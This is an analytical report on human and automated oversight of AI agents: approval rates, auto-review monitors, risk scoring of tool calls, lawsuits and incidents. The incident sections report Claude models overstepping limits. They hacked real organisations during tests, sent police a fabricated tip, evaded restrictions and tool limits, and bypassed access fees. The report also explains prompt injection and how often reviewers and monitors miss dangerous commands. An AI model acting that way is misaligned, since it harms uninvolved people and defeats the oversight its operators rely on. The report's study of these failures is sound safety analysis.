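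Trust could explain this, but several interviewed users did other work while Computer ran, and people can't stop a run they aren't watching. Someone who dislikes where a job is heading can also refuse an approval prompt instead of pressing stop. The sample also excludes sessions in which a user noticed a misunderstanding at once and quit before Computer used an execution tool.

### Experienced users of Claude Code

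At the end of 2025, Claude Code asked for permission by default before running commands, editing files or reading files outside its starting folder, according to the AI Agent Index's *Claude Code* page. Users could turn these prompts off. Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while those who had reached 750 sessions used it in over 40%. Interruptions also rose with experience, from 5% of turns among people with around 10 sessions to about 9% among more experienced users.

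Anthropic's explanation is that people supervise differently as they gain experience. New users check each action beforehand, so they have little reason to interrupt. Experienced users let Claude work and step in when something goes wrong, which Anthropic takes as a sign of active monitoring. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also concludes that people still oversee agents but do so differently, though it relies on Anthropic's data and so isn't independent evidence.

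Anthropic acknowledges two other possible explanations for these figures. Approval prompts are on by default, so part of the rise in automatic approval may come from users discovering that they can turn them off. Experienced users may also take on harder jobs that need more correction.

The most experienced users were also an unusual group. The data covers people who signed up after September 19, 2025, and Anthropic published the study on February 18, 2026, so anyone with 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. People who tried Claude Code and gave up never reached 750 sessions, so the rise may partly reflect who stayed, as well as any change in how the same people worked.

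Interruptions could also rise automatically when people stop approving each action. A user who sees every action in advance can say no at the prompt, while a user on automatic approval has to interrupt. But this could account for the whole rise only if the two ways of working had very different interruption rates. If 20% of new users' turns and 40% of experienced users' turns ran on automatic approval, the rates would have to be 21% of turns with it and 1% without it:

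0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 21% = 5%

0.6 × 1% + 0.4 × 21% = 9%

A 21-fold difference seems too large, so something else probably contributed, whether harder work or closer attention.

Anthropic had Claude classify 500,000 interruptions and found that users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%). Another 17% interrupted because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. These users were clearly paying some attention, but mostly to steer the work, so the interruption rate is a poor measure of how often people catch a dangerous action.

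*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) analysed the Claude Code sessions in its public dataset of coding conversations. Users interrupted between 3.5% and 5.2% of turns, depending on how much of the code the agent wrote. Claude stopped to ask for clarification in only about 3%, whereas Anthropic had found that Claude asked more often than users interrupted. The interruption rate stayed stable over the months of the study, but this doesn't contradict Anthropic's result, because *SWE-chat* tracked the rate over calendar time and not as each user gained experience. *SWE-chat* also covers a different group of people, open-source developers who chose to publish their sessions.

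In the same data, users corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure after about 46% of prompts. That is roughly ten times as often as they interrupted it, so most of the supervision visible in these logs came after the agent had finished its turn. Checking afterwards works reasonably well for code, which a developer can discard before anyone uses it, but a user who supervised an email agent this way would catch mistakes only after the emails had been sent.

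Interviews and user studies also suggest that people who monitor agents rarely watch the whole run. In *From Watching to Steering* (2026), participants using a tool that displays an agent's steps mostly looked for answers to specific questions, and some cared mainly about the outcome. *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) found that developers delegate some of their supervision, especially reviewing, to other agents. A log of human interruptions would not include that work.

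### What an approval is worth

An approval looks the same in a log whether the user studied the action or clicked without reading. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. How closely they checked an agent depended on their trust in it, the importance of the task and how much time they had. The researchers warn that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue, so a product shouldn't treat them as evidence of a lasting preference.

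Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans Claude shows them. Most commands are harmless, so even a careful user would approve nearly all of them, and the 97% approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless.

An experiment in the same article is better evidence. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on a coding task and, partway through, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automatic check, a separate model that reviews each action, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers refused only 6 commands that the check did not block, so combining the two would have raised the number stopped from 937 to 943.

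The testers worked on somebody else's code in a test environment, so they risked nothing of their own. People might be more careful with their own files. Anthropic was also arguing for a feature that it was about to turn on by default.

People did much better in an experiment about everyday tasks. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had requested. Some participants approved each action, some had a model review the actions, and others wrote rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data.

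Participants who wrote rules stopped the fewest unrequested actions, 97 of 245, or about 40%. Yan's comparisons imply that requiring approval for each action stopped about 60% and that the model's review stopped about 54%. The rules did poorly mainly because participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, which put off the decision until the agent asked. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went through, participants had approved 133 when asked.

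The difference between 60% and 13.6% is probably due largely to how often bad actions occurred in each test. More than a third of the actions in Yan's simulated day were unrequested, so participants had good reason to expect trouble. Anthropic's testers faced one dangerous command among many harmless ones, which is closer to ordinary use. Even in Yan's easier test, about 40% of the unrequested actions got past people who approved every step.

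### Letting software approve

Companies have started to use a second model to approve agents' actions. On August 14, 2026, Anthropic made its automatic check the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and Team plans. When the check blocks an action, Claude usually tries a safer approach or asks the user.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's auto-review makes Codex ask users for approval about 200 times less often. In the paper's example of 10,000 actions from OpenAI's own use, 9,280 stayed inside a sandbox, a restricted workspace where Codex can act freely. The other 720 would each have needed the user's approval without auto-review. The reviewing model allowed 713 of them and refused 7. Codex found another way to proceed after 4 of the refusals, so only 3 actions reached the user.

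The coding tool Cursor has a similar feature. *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* (Gomes and McPeak) reports that Cursor interrupts the user at least once in about 7% of chats that use it. The comparable figure for Computer is 24.2% of sessions with an approval prompt, but coding agents can do much of their work in a sandbox, while Computer often works in other people's applications.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automatic check. This supports the automatic check, but users chose their own mode and may have used the two for different work. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions, so if the safety systems flagged minor problems more readily in one mode, that mode's share of serious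 cases would look lower. The developer and blogger Willison (2026) agrees that constant prompts don't produce safe behaviour, but notes that an 89% success rate still lets 11% of dangerous commands through. He also wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about resisting attacks.

The change also makes newer logs harder to compare with older ones. In Anthropic's February figures, a session with full automatic approval ran without anyone checking its actions in advance. A session without prompts in late 2026 may have had a model check every risky step or may have had no checks at all, since a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission checks bypassed in mid-2026. A fall in prompts therefore no longer measures how much users trust the agent.

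### Scoring a million actions

To estimate what agents do and how risky it is, Anthropic drew a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from customers' use of its API. Claude rated each one from 1 to 10 for risk, where 1 means that a mistake would have no consequences and 10 that it could cause substantial harm. It also rated autonomy from 1 to 10, with low scores for following explicit instructions and high scores for acting independently. Anthropic then grouped similar calls and averaged their scores:

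| Group of tool calls | Average risk | Average autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Adding hidden code that steals access keys | 6.0 | 8.0 |
| Retrieving patients' medical records | 4.4 | 3.2 |
| Putting bug fixes into live web applications | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| Trading cryptocurrency for profit | 2.2 | 7.7 |
| Sending meeting reminders | 1.7 | 7.6 |

Retrieving medical records scored twice as high for risk as trading cryptocurrency, although it only reads information, so whether an agent reads or acts is a poor guide to how much harm it could do. Part of this difference may be an artefact, because Anthropic can't tell whether the trades were real, and it believes that many of the attempts to steal data were security tests. Claude also assigned the scores without fixed criteria, so they are better for comparing groups than for judging any one group.

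Most groups had low average risk scores, but an average can hide a few dangerous calls. If 990 calls in a group of 1,000 scored 1 and the other 10 scored 10, the group's average would be 1.09.

Claude also classified 80% of the calls as coming from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of calls, and 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

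### Eight thousand in a million

At a rate of 0.8%, about 8,000 of every million tool calls can't be undone. Most of these are probably actions the user wanted, such as sending an email to the right customer. If 1% of the 8,000 were mistakes, there would be 80 permanent errors per million calls.

The 8,000 figure is uncertain because irreversible calls are so rare that small labelling errors can change the count substantially. If Claude labelled 90% of irreversible calls correctly but also mislabelled 0.5% of reversible calls as irreversible, the true number would be only about 3,400. If it missed half of the irreversible calls and mislabelled no reversible ones, the true number would be 16,000.

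The 73% doesn't mean that a person approved nearly three-quarters of the actions. Anthropic checked the labels and found that Claude was nearly always right when it reported no human involvement, but sometimes reported involvement where there was none. For example, a call may include a user's message that the agent is moderating, even though nobody is directing the agent. On the other hand, a customer's staff may review the work later, outside the data Anthropic can see.

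Even if the 73% figure is accurate, it doesn't show whether people supervised the actions that mattered most. The other 27% amounts to 270,000 calls in every million, which could include all 8,000 irreversible ones. To settle this, Anthropic would have to report how many irreversible calls had a person involved.

People were less involved in complex work. They had some involvement in 87% of calls for the simplest tasks and 67% of calls for highly complex ones. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, and that experienced users, who delegate more, may also bring the hardest tasks.

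### Counting calls instead of jobs

Software engineering accounts for nearly half of the tool calls in Anthropic's sample, but probably a much smaller share of the jobs people gave to agents. A coding agent may read, edit and test the same files dozens of times, with each step counted as a call, while an agent that sends a reminder may need only one or two calls. Anthropic notes that its sample over-represents long sequences of tool calls.

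An invented set of 10,000 calls that matches the published shares illustrates the effect:

| Kind of work | Jobs | Calls per job | Calls | Irreversible calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 100 | 50 | 5,000 | 0 |
| Everything else | 500 | 10 | 5,000 | 80 |
| Total | 600 | | 10,000 | 80 |

Coding makes up half of the calls but 17% of the jobs. Irreversible calls are 0.8% of the total, but if each belongs to a different job, 13% of all jobs and 16% of non-coding jobs include one. A person deciding whether to let an agent handle their email would want to know the share of jobs that include an irreversible call. Anthropic can't calculate this share for API customers because it studies their calls one at a time.

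### What the tools allow

The tools developers publish and install show what agents could do, beyond the actions recorded in their tool calls. Stein sorts public MCP tools into perception, reasoning and action. Stein also separates general-purpose tools, which work in open environments such as the web or a whole computer, from narrow ones, which work with a single service or a fixed source of data.

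| | Share of published tools | Share of downloads |
|---|---|---|
| Perception (reading data) | 50.6% | 31.7% |
| Reasoning (analysing data) | 13.4% | 3.3% |
| Action (changing something) | 36.0% | 64.8% |
| Open environment | 14.3% | 45.4% |
| Constrained environment | 85.7% | 54.6% |

Developers have published more tools for reading than for acting, but they download the ones that act far more. Action tools rose from 27% to 65% of downloads in 16 months, and from 21% to 71% among tools from registered companies. General-purpose tools rose from 41% to 50% of downloads. The two trends are connected, since 94% of downloads of general-purpose servers involved tools that can act, while 95% of downloaded perception tools, which read data, work in constrained environments.

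Downloads of perception and reasoning tools together rose more than 80-fold between January 2025 and February 2026, even as their share fell, because total downloads grew from about 80,000 to 14 million.

Stein's method of counting downloads may also exaggerate the share of action tools. Developers download whole servers, and the study counts each download as one use of every tool on the server. Suppose a browser server has 20 tools, 15 of which click, type or otherwise act, and a search server has one tool. If developers download each server 100 times, action tools account for 1,500 of the 2,100 counted uses, or 71%, even though half of the downloads were for a server that can only search.

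The 9-point rise in general-purpose tools is less certain than the 38-point rise in action tools, because it is smaller and its labels are less reliable. Human experts agreed with 81% of the automatic labels that classified tools as perception, reasoning or action, but with only 72% of those that classified servers as being for open or constrained environments.

The 65% figure for action tools is compatible with Anthropic's 0.8% figure for irreversible calls. Editing a file counts as an action, but the user can usually restore the old version. Also, an agent with a tool for sending email may use it only once in a hundred steps.

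Stein also estimated the stakes using a US survey in which workers rated how much their decisions affect other people, money or reputation. Most action tools support occupations in the middle of that scale, such as computer systems administration. Finance is the main exception, with more tools than its high stakes would predict. But each tool gets the rating of its occupation, so a program that processes medical images gets the same rating as one that could authorise a prescription.

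The number of public MCP servers with payment tools rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026, about 34-fold. The number of public tools of all kinds rose about 36-fold over the same period, so payment servers grew at about the same rate as tools overall.

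## How answers and actions do harm

An answer does harm through a person who believes or follows it, while an agent can do harm directly. For example, a chatbot might wrongly tell someone that their email provider keeps deleted messages for a year. If the person deletes old mail because of this, they may be unable to recover some of it later. An agent with access to the mailbox could cause the same loss by deleting the wrong messages itself.

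The extra step gives people a chance to catch a mistake. For one use of each kind, the expected harm is roughly:

harm from an answer = chance of a bad answer × chance that someone acts on it × size of the loss

harm from an action = chance of a bad action × chance that nobody stops or reverses it × size of the loss

The steps between a mistake and any harm vary so much that neither kind of use is always safer. Someone who asks a chatbot for a film can ignore a bad suggestion, but a frightened person asking about chest pain may do what the reply recommends. An agent working on a copy of some code can make dozens of mistakes that the developer throws away. But if an agent pays the wrong person, somebody else has to agree to return the money.

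Total harm also depends on the volume of queries. ChatGPT was receiving roughly 750 million requests for practical guidance a day in mid-2025, based on figures from Chatterji and colleagues. If one in a million ended in serious harm, there would be about 750 cases a day. Chat could therefore do more total harm than agents even if the average agentic query were much riskier.

### The lawsuits over ChatGPT

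Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on June 1, 2026. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) names five OpenAI entities. According to ConsumerAffairs (2026), the state alleges that ChatGPT can facilitate violence and self-harm, contributes to addiction among young users, and collects children's data without adequate parental oversight. Fischer reports in *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman* that the attorney general also accused the company of suppressing internal safety warnings.

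According to the privacy group EPIC, Florida is asking the court to find that OpenAI breached a duty of care to consumers and that its distribution of ChatGPT in Florida is a public nuisance. The state also wants limits on the use of minors' data and an order that OpenAI stop misrepresenting ChatGPT as safe.

Less than two weeks later, a coalition of state attorneys general was investigating OpenAI, which said it was cooperating and took their concerns seriously, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General* (2026). Eight more attorneys general sued on October 14, as Tech Policy Press reported in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. They allege, but have not yet proven, that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading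 age-specific protections".

The alleged harms occur in different ways. Dangerous medical advice can cause harm in one reply, while encouraging a delusion probably takes many, with the chatbot agreeing a little more each time with something untrue. A chatbot may fail to discourage suicide without writing anything false. The complaint about children's data is about what people type, so it would apply even if every answer were perfect.

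Proving that an answer caused harm requires comparing what happened with what the person would have done without the chatbot. They might have found the same information through a search engine, or called a friend who would have talked them out of a violent plan. Showing that someone used a chatbot beforehand isn't enough, because chatbots have so many users that some will ask about an illness or a violent plan shortly before something terrible happens, whatever the chatbot replies.

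People are also least able to catch a bad answer where advice matters most, because they often ask about things they don't know. Advice can be right for most people but wrong for the person asking, for instance because they didn't mention another medicine they take. A chatbot can ask about other medicines, but it can't check what the person takes.

Emotional reliance is harder to find in a usage log than bad advice. Someone who talks to a chatbot every night instead of seeing friends may receive only kind and accurate replies. Sampling one message per conversation, as Chatterji and colleagues did, would not reveal the problem. Researchers would have to follow the same people for months, and they would still need to distinguish loneliness that may lead people to use chatbots more from loneliness that heavy use may cause.

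### When an agent misreads the request

An agent asked to unsubscribe someone from promotional emails may mistakenly include their child's school newsletter. A chatbot that made the same mistake would only put the newsletter on a list, where the person could see the error. If the agent has already unsubscribed them, they might not find out until they miss a parents' evening.

Shome, Krishnan and Das (2026), in *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, watched 31 people run into misunderstandings of this sort. Most used chatbots often, but none had used an agent. In one-hour sessions, each tried two tasks with OpenAI's Operator, an early browser agent, or Manus, a general-purpose agent. They planned a three-day holiday, made slides for a talk, or worked out how to spend $2,000 on their own development.

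Some participants typed only the first step of a task, expecting to give the next one when the agent had finished, but the agents treated that step as the whole task. Operator asked people to take control of its browser to sign in to Google Slides, and some thought it was asking them to make the slides themselves. One person wanted a talk about bats and got little more than a series of pictures, which would have suited an expert. Another complained that the agent planning a holiday never asked whether they wanted one bed or two.

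Fourteen of the 31 ran into at least one operational error, such as a website blocking the agent as a bot. Operator generally froze without an error message, and many people didn't realise anything had failed. Some blamed their computer or their own inexperience.

Participants still completed most of the tasks, which the researchers had deliberately kept simple, and they liked the agents. Average scores on a standard usability scale ranged from about 70 to 91 out of 100, and people were forgiving even when a task failed. So good ratings from new users don't show that an agent understood them.

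Shome and colleagues argue that a poor prompt to a chatbot may require another turn, while one to an agent can start a long series of steps with irreversible effects. The argument is persuasive, but the study tests only part of it. It had no chatbot for comparison, so it can't show that misunderstandings are more common with agents. It also recorded confusion and failed steps rather than financial or other lasting losses. Of the 31 participants, 45% met an error, but the share could easily be anywhere from 29% to 62% in a larger group of similar people. Operator has also been replaced twice since the study.

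An agent in the study also gave a harmful answer. When asked how to spend the $2,000, Manus recommended courses that didn't exist, even though it had searched the web. The participant noticed, but someone who didn't might have planned a career change around one of those courses. The loss would have come from the answer itself rather than from the agent's use of its browser and tools.

### Actions nobody can take back

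People can undo an action only while they still control its effects. For example, they can cancel an order before the shop sends it, but not always afterwards.

Tests of Claude's hacking abilities produced an extreme case in 2026. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained access to other organisations' systems. Claude was told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the real internet. In one incident, a model uploaded harmful software, which 15 systems downloaded and ran before anyone removed it, according to Android Authority's *Anthropic found Claude hacking real companies during supposedly sealed tests* (2026). The removal couldn't undo what the software had already done on those systems.

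The same commands would have harmed nobody if the environment had actually been simulated. A reviewer who read only the test's description and the commands could have approved every one. To judge the risk of an action, a reviewer also has to know what the agent is connected to, and the people who ran the test were wrong about that.

These models ran without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic's released products have, so the incident is weak evidence of what customers should expect. If a customer's agent does something irreversible, it is more likely to be sending an email. Anthropic estimates that only 0.8% of tool calls can't be undone and that 80% of tool calls come from agents with at least one safeguard.

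A common precaution is to have the agent prepare everything and stop before the last step, but this works only if the agent does stop. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reported another case that Anthropic disclosed, in which a model submitted forms to a government website when it should have stopped before submission. A product can enforce this limit more reliably by withholding the tool that submits the form, though an agent that controls a whole browser can usually click any button on the page.

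### Instructions from strangers

Agents read a lot of text that their users didn't write, including web pages, reviews and incoming email. Any of it can contain a prompt injection, which is text that the agent wrongly treats as an instruction from its user. The agent already has the user's access, so an attacker doesn't need to break into anything.

Comet's assistant takes screenshots of the page in the browser, sends them to Perplexity's servers and receives directions for the next step, according to Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*. Anything visible on the page can therefore influence where the agent clicks, whether it comes from the shop or from a stranger who left a review. In ReAct's notation, the user's request and the stranger's words are both part of the context from which the model picks its next action. Developers train models to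 tell the two apart, but the model has to make that judgement from the text.

A chatbot that searches the web is exposed to the same text. That text can make its answer misleading, but the user may not believe it. An agent connected to a mailbox might forward private messages instead. The harm depends on what the agent can access, so an agent that can only read public pages can do much less damage than one that is logged in to the user's bank. Requiring approval before the agent sends or buys anything also helps, if the user reads the request.

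Developers measure the danger by planting such text in tests and counting how often the agent follows it. The resulting percentage is easily mistaken for the chance that a user comes to harm, which also depends on how often the agent meets an attack. In an invented example, an agent follows one planted instruction in 100 and reads 50 pages a day, and one page in 100,000 contains an attack. The agent would meet about 0.18 attacks a year, and about one user in 550 would suffer a successful one, or about 18,000 people a year among 10 million users. Of these figures, the share of pages with an attack is the one that nobody can measure in a laboratory.

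The test's percentage also depends on how hard the testers try. At a success rate of 1% per attempt, an attacker with 100 independent attempts would get through at least once about 63% of the time (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). Real attempts aren't independent, because an attacker can study each failure and reword the text, and a wording that works on one user's agent will probably work on many others. To compare two agents' rates, a reader needs to know how many attempts the testers made, whether they could adapt, whether the product's safeguards were on, and whether a success meant one wrong step or the whole attack.

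### A false tip to the police

On July 18, 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a form about unsolved murders on a Philadelphia police website and said it might have information about a case. Anthropic was running an automated test in which the model invented and carried out sample tasks on randomly chosen web pages. The victim's family and the police had no part in the test and no way to refuse.

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the tip from Anthropic's report. The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description near the street named on the page, but the page gave no description of the killer. Anthropic had told the model never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, "but the instructions did not rule out form submissions."

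The police learned of the tip from Anthropic on October 7. According to Fortune, they then found it in the website's records, where it had been marked as spam and never forwarded to them. The department called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

This harm would have needed both routes, because the agent gave the police a false statement that could do damage only if an investigator believed it. Detectives might then have spent days looking for someone who didn't exist, or questioned a real person. The spam label prevented this, although nobody had put it there to catch AI models.

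Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) covers only the company's evaluations and internal use, so none of its cases comes from an ordinary customer. Claude submitted forms by mistake, exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, got around restrictions on data that required a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on a tool for fetching pages. Some of the websites involved belonged to federal, state or local government agencies.

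Anthropic says the cases had minimal real-world impact. It describes most of them as "persistence", meaning that Claude worked around a restriction when it couldn't complete a task as given. The false tip doesn't fit that description well, because no instruction forbade using forms, so Claude had no restriction to work around. It looks more like a gap in the instructions, a problem Shome and colleagues' participants also had, though here the person who wrote the instructions worked at an AI company.

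Customers' agents also encounter forms that their instructions don't mention, so something similar could happen to them. But most customers don't send agents to random pages to make up tasks, and an agent with a specific task has less reason to report a murder.

### Amazon's case against Perplexity

An agent can also affect a third party while doing exactly what its user wants. Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 over shopping by Perplexity's Comet browser. Amazon accused Perplexity of failing to disclose when Comet was shopping for a customer and of refusing to stop when asked, according to Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Wins Court Order Blocking Perplexity’s AI Shopping Bots* (2026). On March 9, 2026, a federal judge temporarily blocked Comet from shopping on Amazon.

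The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, threw out that order on August 4. The US computer fraud law applies to whoever accesses a computer without authorisation. The court found that the shopper is the one who accesses Amazon's system, using Comet's assistant as a tool. Comet runs on the shopper's own machine, and Perplexity's servers never connect to Amazon's. Amazon's argument under California's similar law failed for the same reason.

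*Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) stresses that the ruling is narrow. The judges wrote that they were not creating "a new legal regime governing agentic AI", and they left open whether Perplexity could be liable in other ways, including for wrongs that computer-crime laws don't cover. The reasoning depends on where the browser runs, so it may not protect an agent whose browser runs on its developer's computers, such as ChatGPT when it uses its cloud browser.

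If it is the shopper who enters Amazon's system, the shopper may also be to blame when Amazon objects. The judges worried that Amazon's reading of the law could expose ordinary users to criminal charges. They also noted that Amazon can still set terms of service for its customers. In comments on the article, Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law, asks whether Amazon could now bring claims against those customers, many of whom have probably never read the terms.

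On September 10, the Ninth Circuit left its ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Amazon filed an amended complaint on September 21, accusing Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that its own servers contradicted. Constantin reports in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026) that Amazon now relies on contract law. The appeal decided only the temporary order, so the lower court still has to decide the case.

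Amazon also began blocking Muse, an assistant from Meta, on September 20. Amazon says that Muse doesn't identify itself while browsing and appears to store customers' login details, which could put shoppers at risk. When Meta launched Muse, it said the agent can't see people's passwords or payment details. Amazon also objects that agents skip the personalised parts of its pages. This hurts Amazon, but a shopper who doesn't want recommendations might consider it a benefit.

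### Incidents without a number of uses

To calculate how often a kind of use does harm, researchers need both the number of incidents and the total number of uses. Incident lists don't include the total for ordinary customers. In the OECD's public monitor of AI incidents, the entry *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) describes break-ins at three organisations but doesn't give the number of tests without one.

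Anthropic's searches of its own tests are a rare exception, and they show how much the rate of harm depends on which runs are counted. Anthropic first reviewed 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet and found three incidents, according to Fortune (2026). After discovering a fourth that the review had missed, it searched about 481 million transcripts, of which 9.2 million showed signs of internet access. The UK AI Security Institute ran a separate test of Claude Mythos 5, with internet access on and cyber safeguards off. In 9 of the 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

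| Incidents or runs | Out of | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| 9 runs | 43 runs of one hacking test by the UK institute | 1 in 5 |
| 3 incidents | 141,006 test runs with possible internet access | 1 in 47,000 |
| 4 incidents | 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access | 1 in 2.3 million |
| 4 incidents | 481 million transcripts of all kinds | 1 in 120 million |

The last two rows describe the same four incidents. The larger total includes many transcripts in which Claude had no way to reach anyone's system, so the rate of one in 120 million mostly reflects how widely Anthropic searched. The UK figure comes from one model on one kind of task, so using it to estimate the rate in everyday use would be just as misleading.

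The count of incidents is uncertain too. Anthropic used Claude to review the 9.2 million transcripts and found the four known incidents again, but no others as severe. That is reassuring, but a search that catches only half of all incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time. Anthropic's review also counted only cases of similar or worse severity, so it left out lesser ones like the false tip.

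For public lists, the number of reports depends on how often anyone notices the harm:

reported incidents = number of uses × rate of harm × share of harm that people notice and report

If a list had 30 incidents from agents and 30 from chatbots, and chatbots were used 100 times as often, agents would appear 100 times as dangerous per use. But if people were ten times as likely to notice and report harm from an agent, agents would really be 10 times as dangerous. Reporting could well be that uneven. The false tip stayed in the police website's records until Anthropic pointed it out, whereas a person who takes the wrong dose of a medicine may never mention that a chatbot suggested it.

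News coverage inflates the count when several reports describe the same event. Anthropic's own report, the articles in Fortune and on Bot Mutiny, and *Anthropic's Claude AI fabricates eyewitness account, submits false murder tip* (Sinkewicz, 2026) all stem from a single tip in Philadelphia. Anyone compiling a list from news stories has to count these as one event. Only the developers know how many sessions customers ran, and calculating a usable rate would require that number for the same products and months as the incidents.
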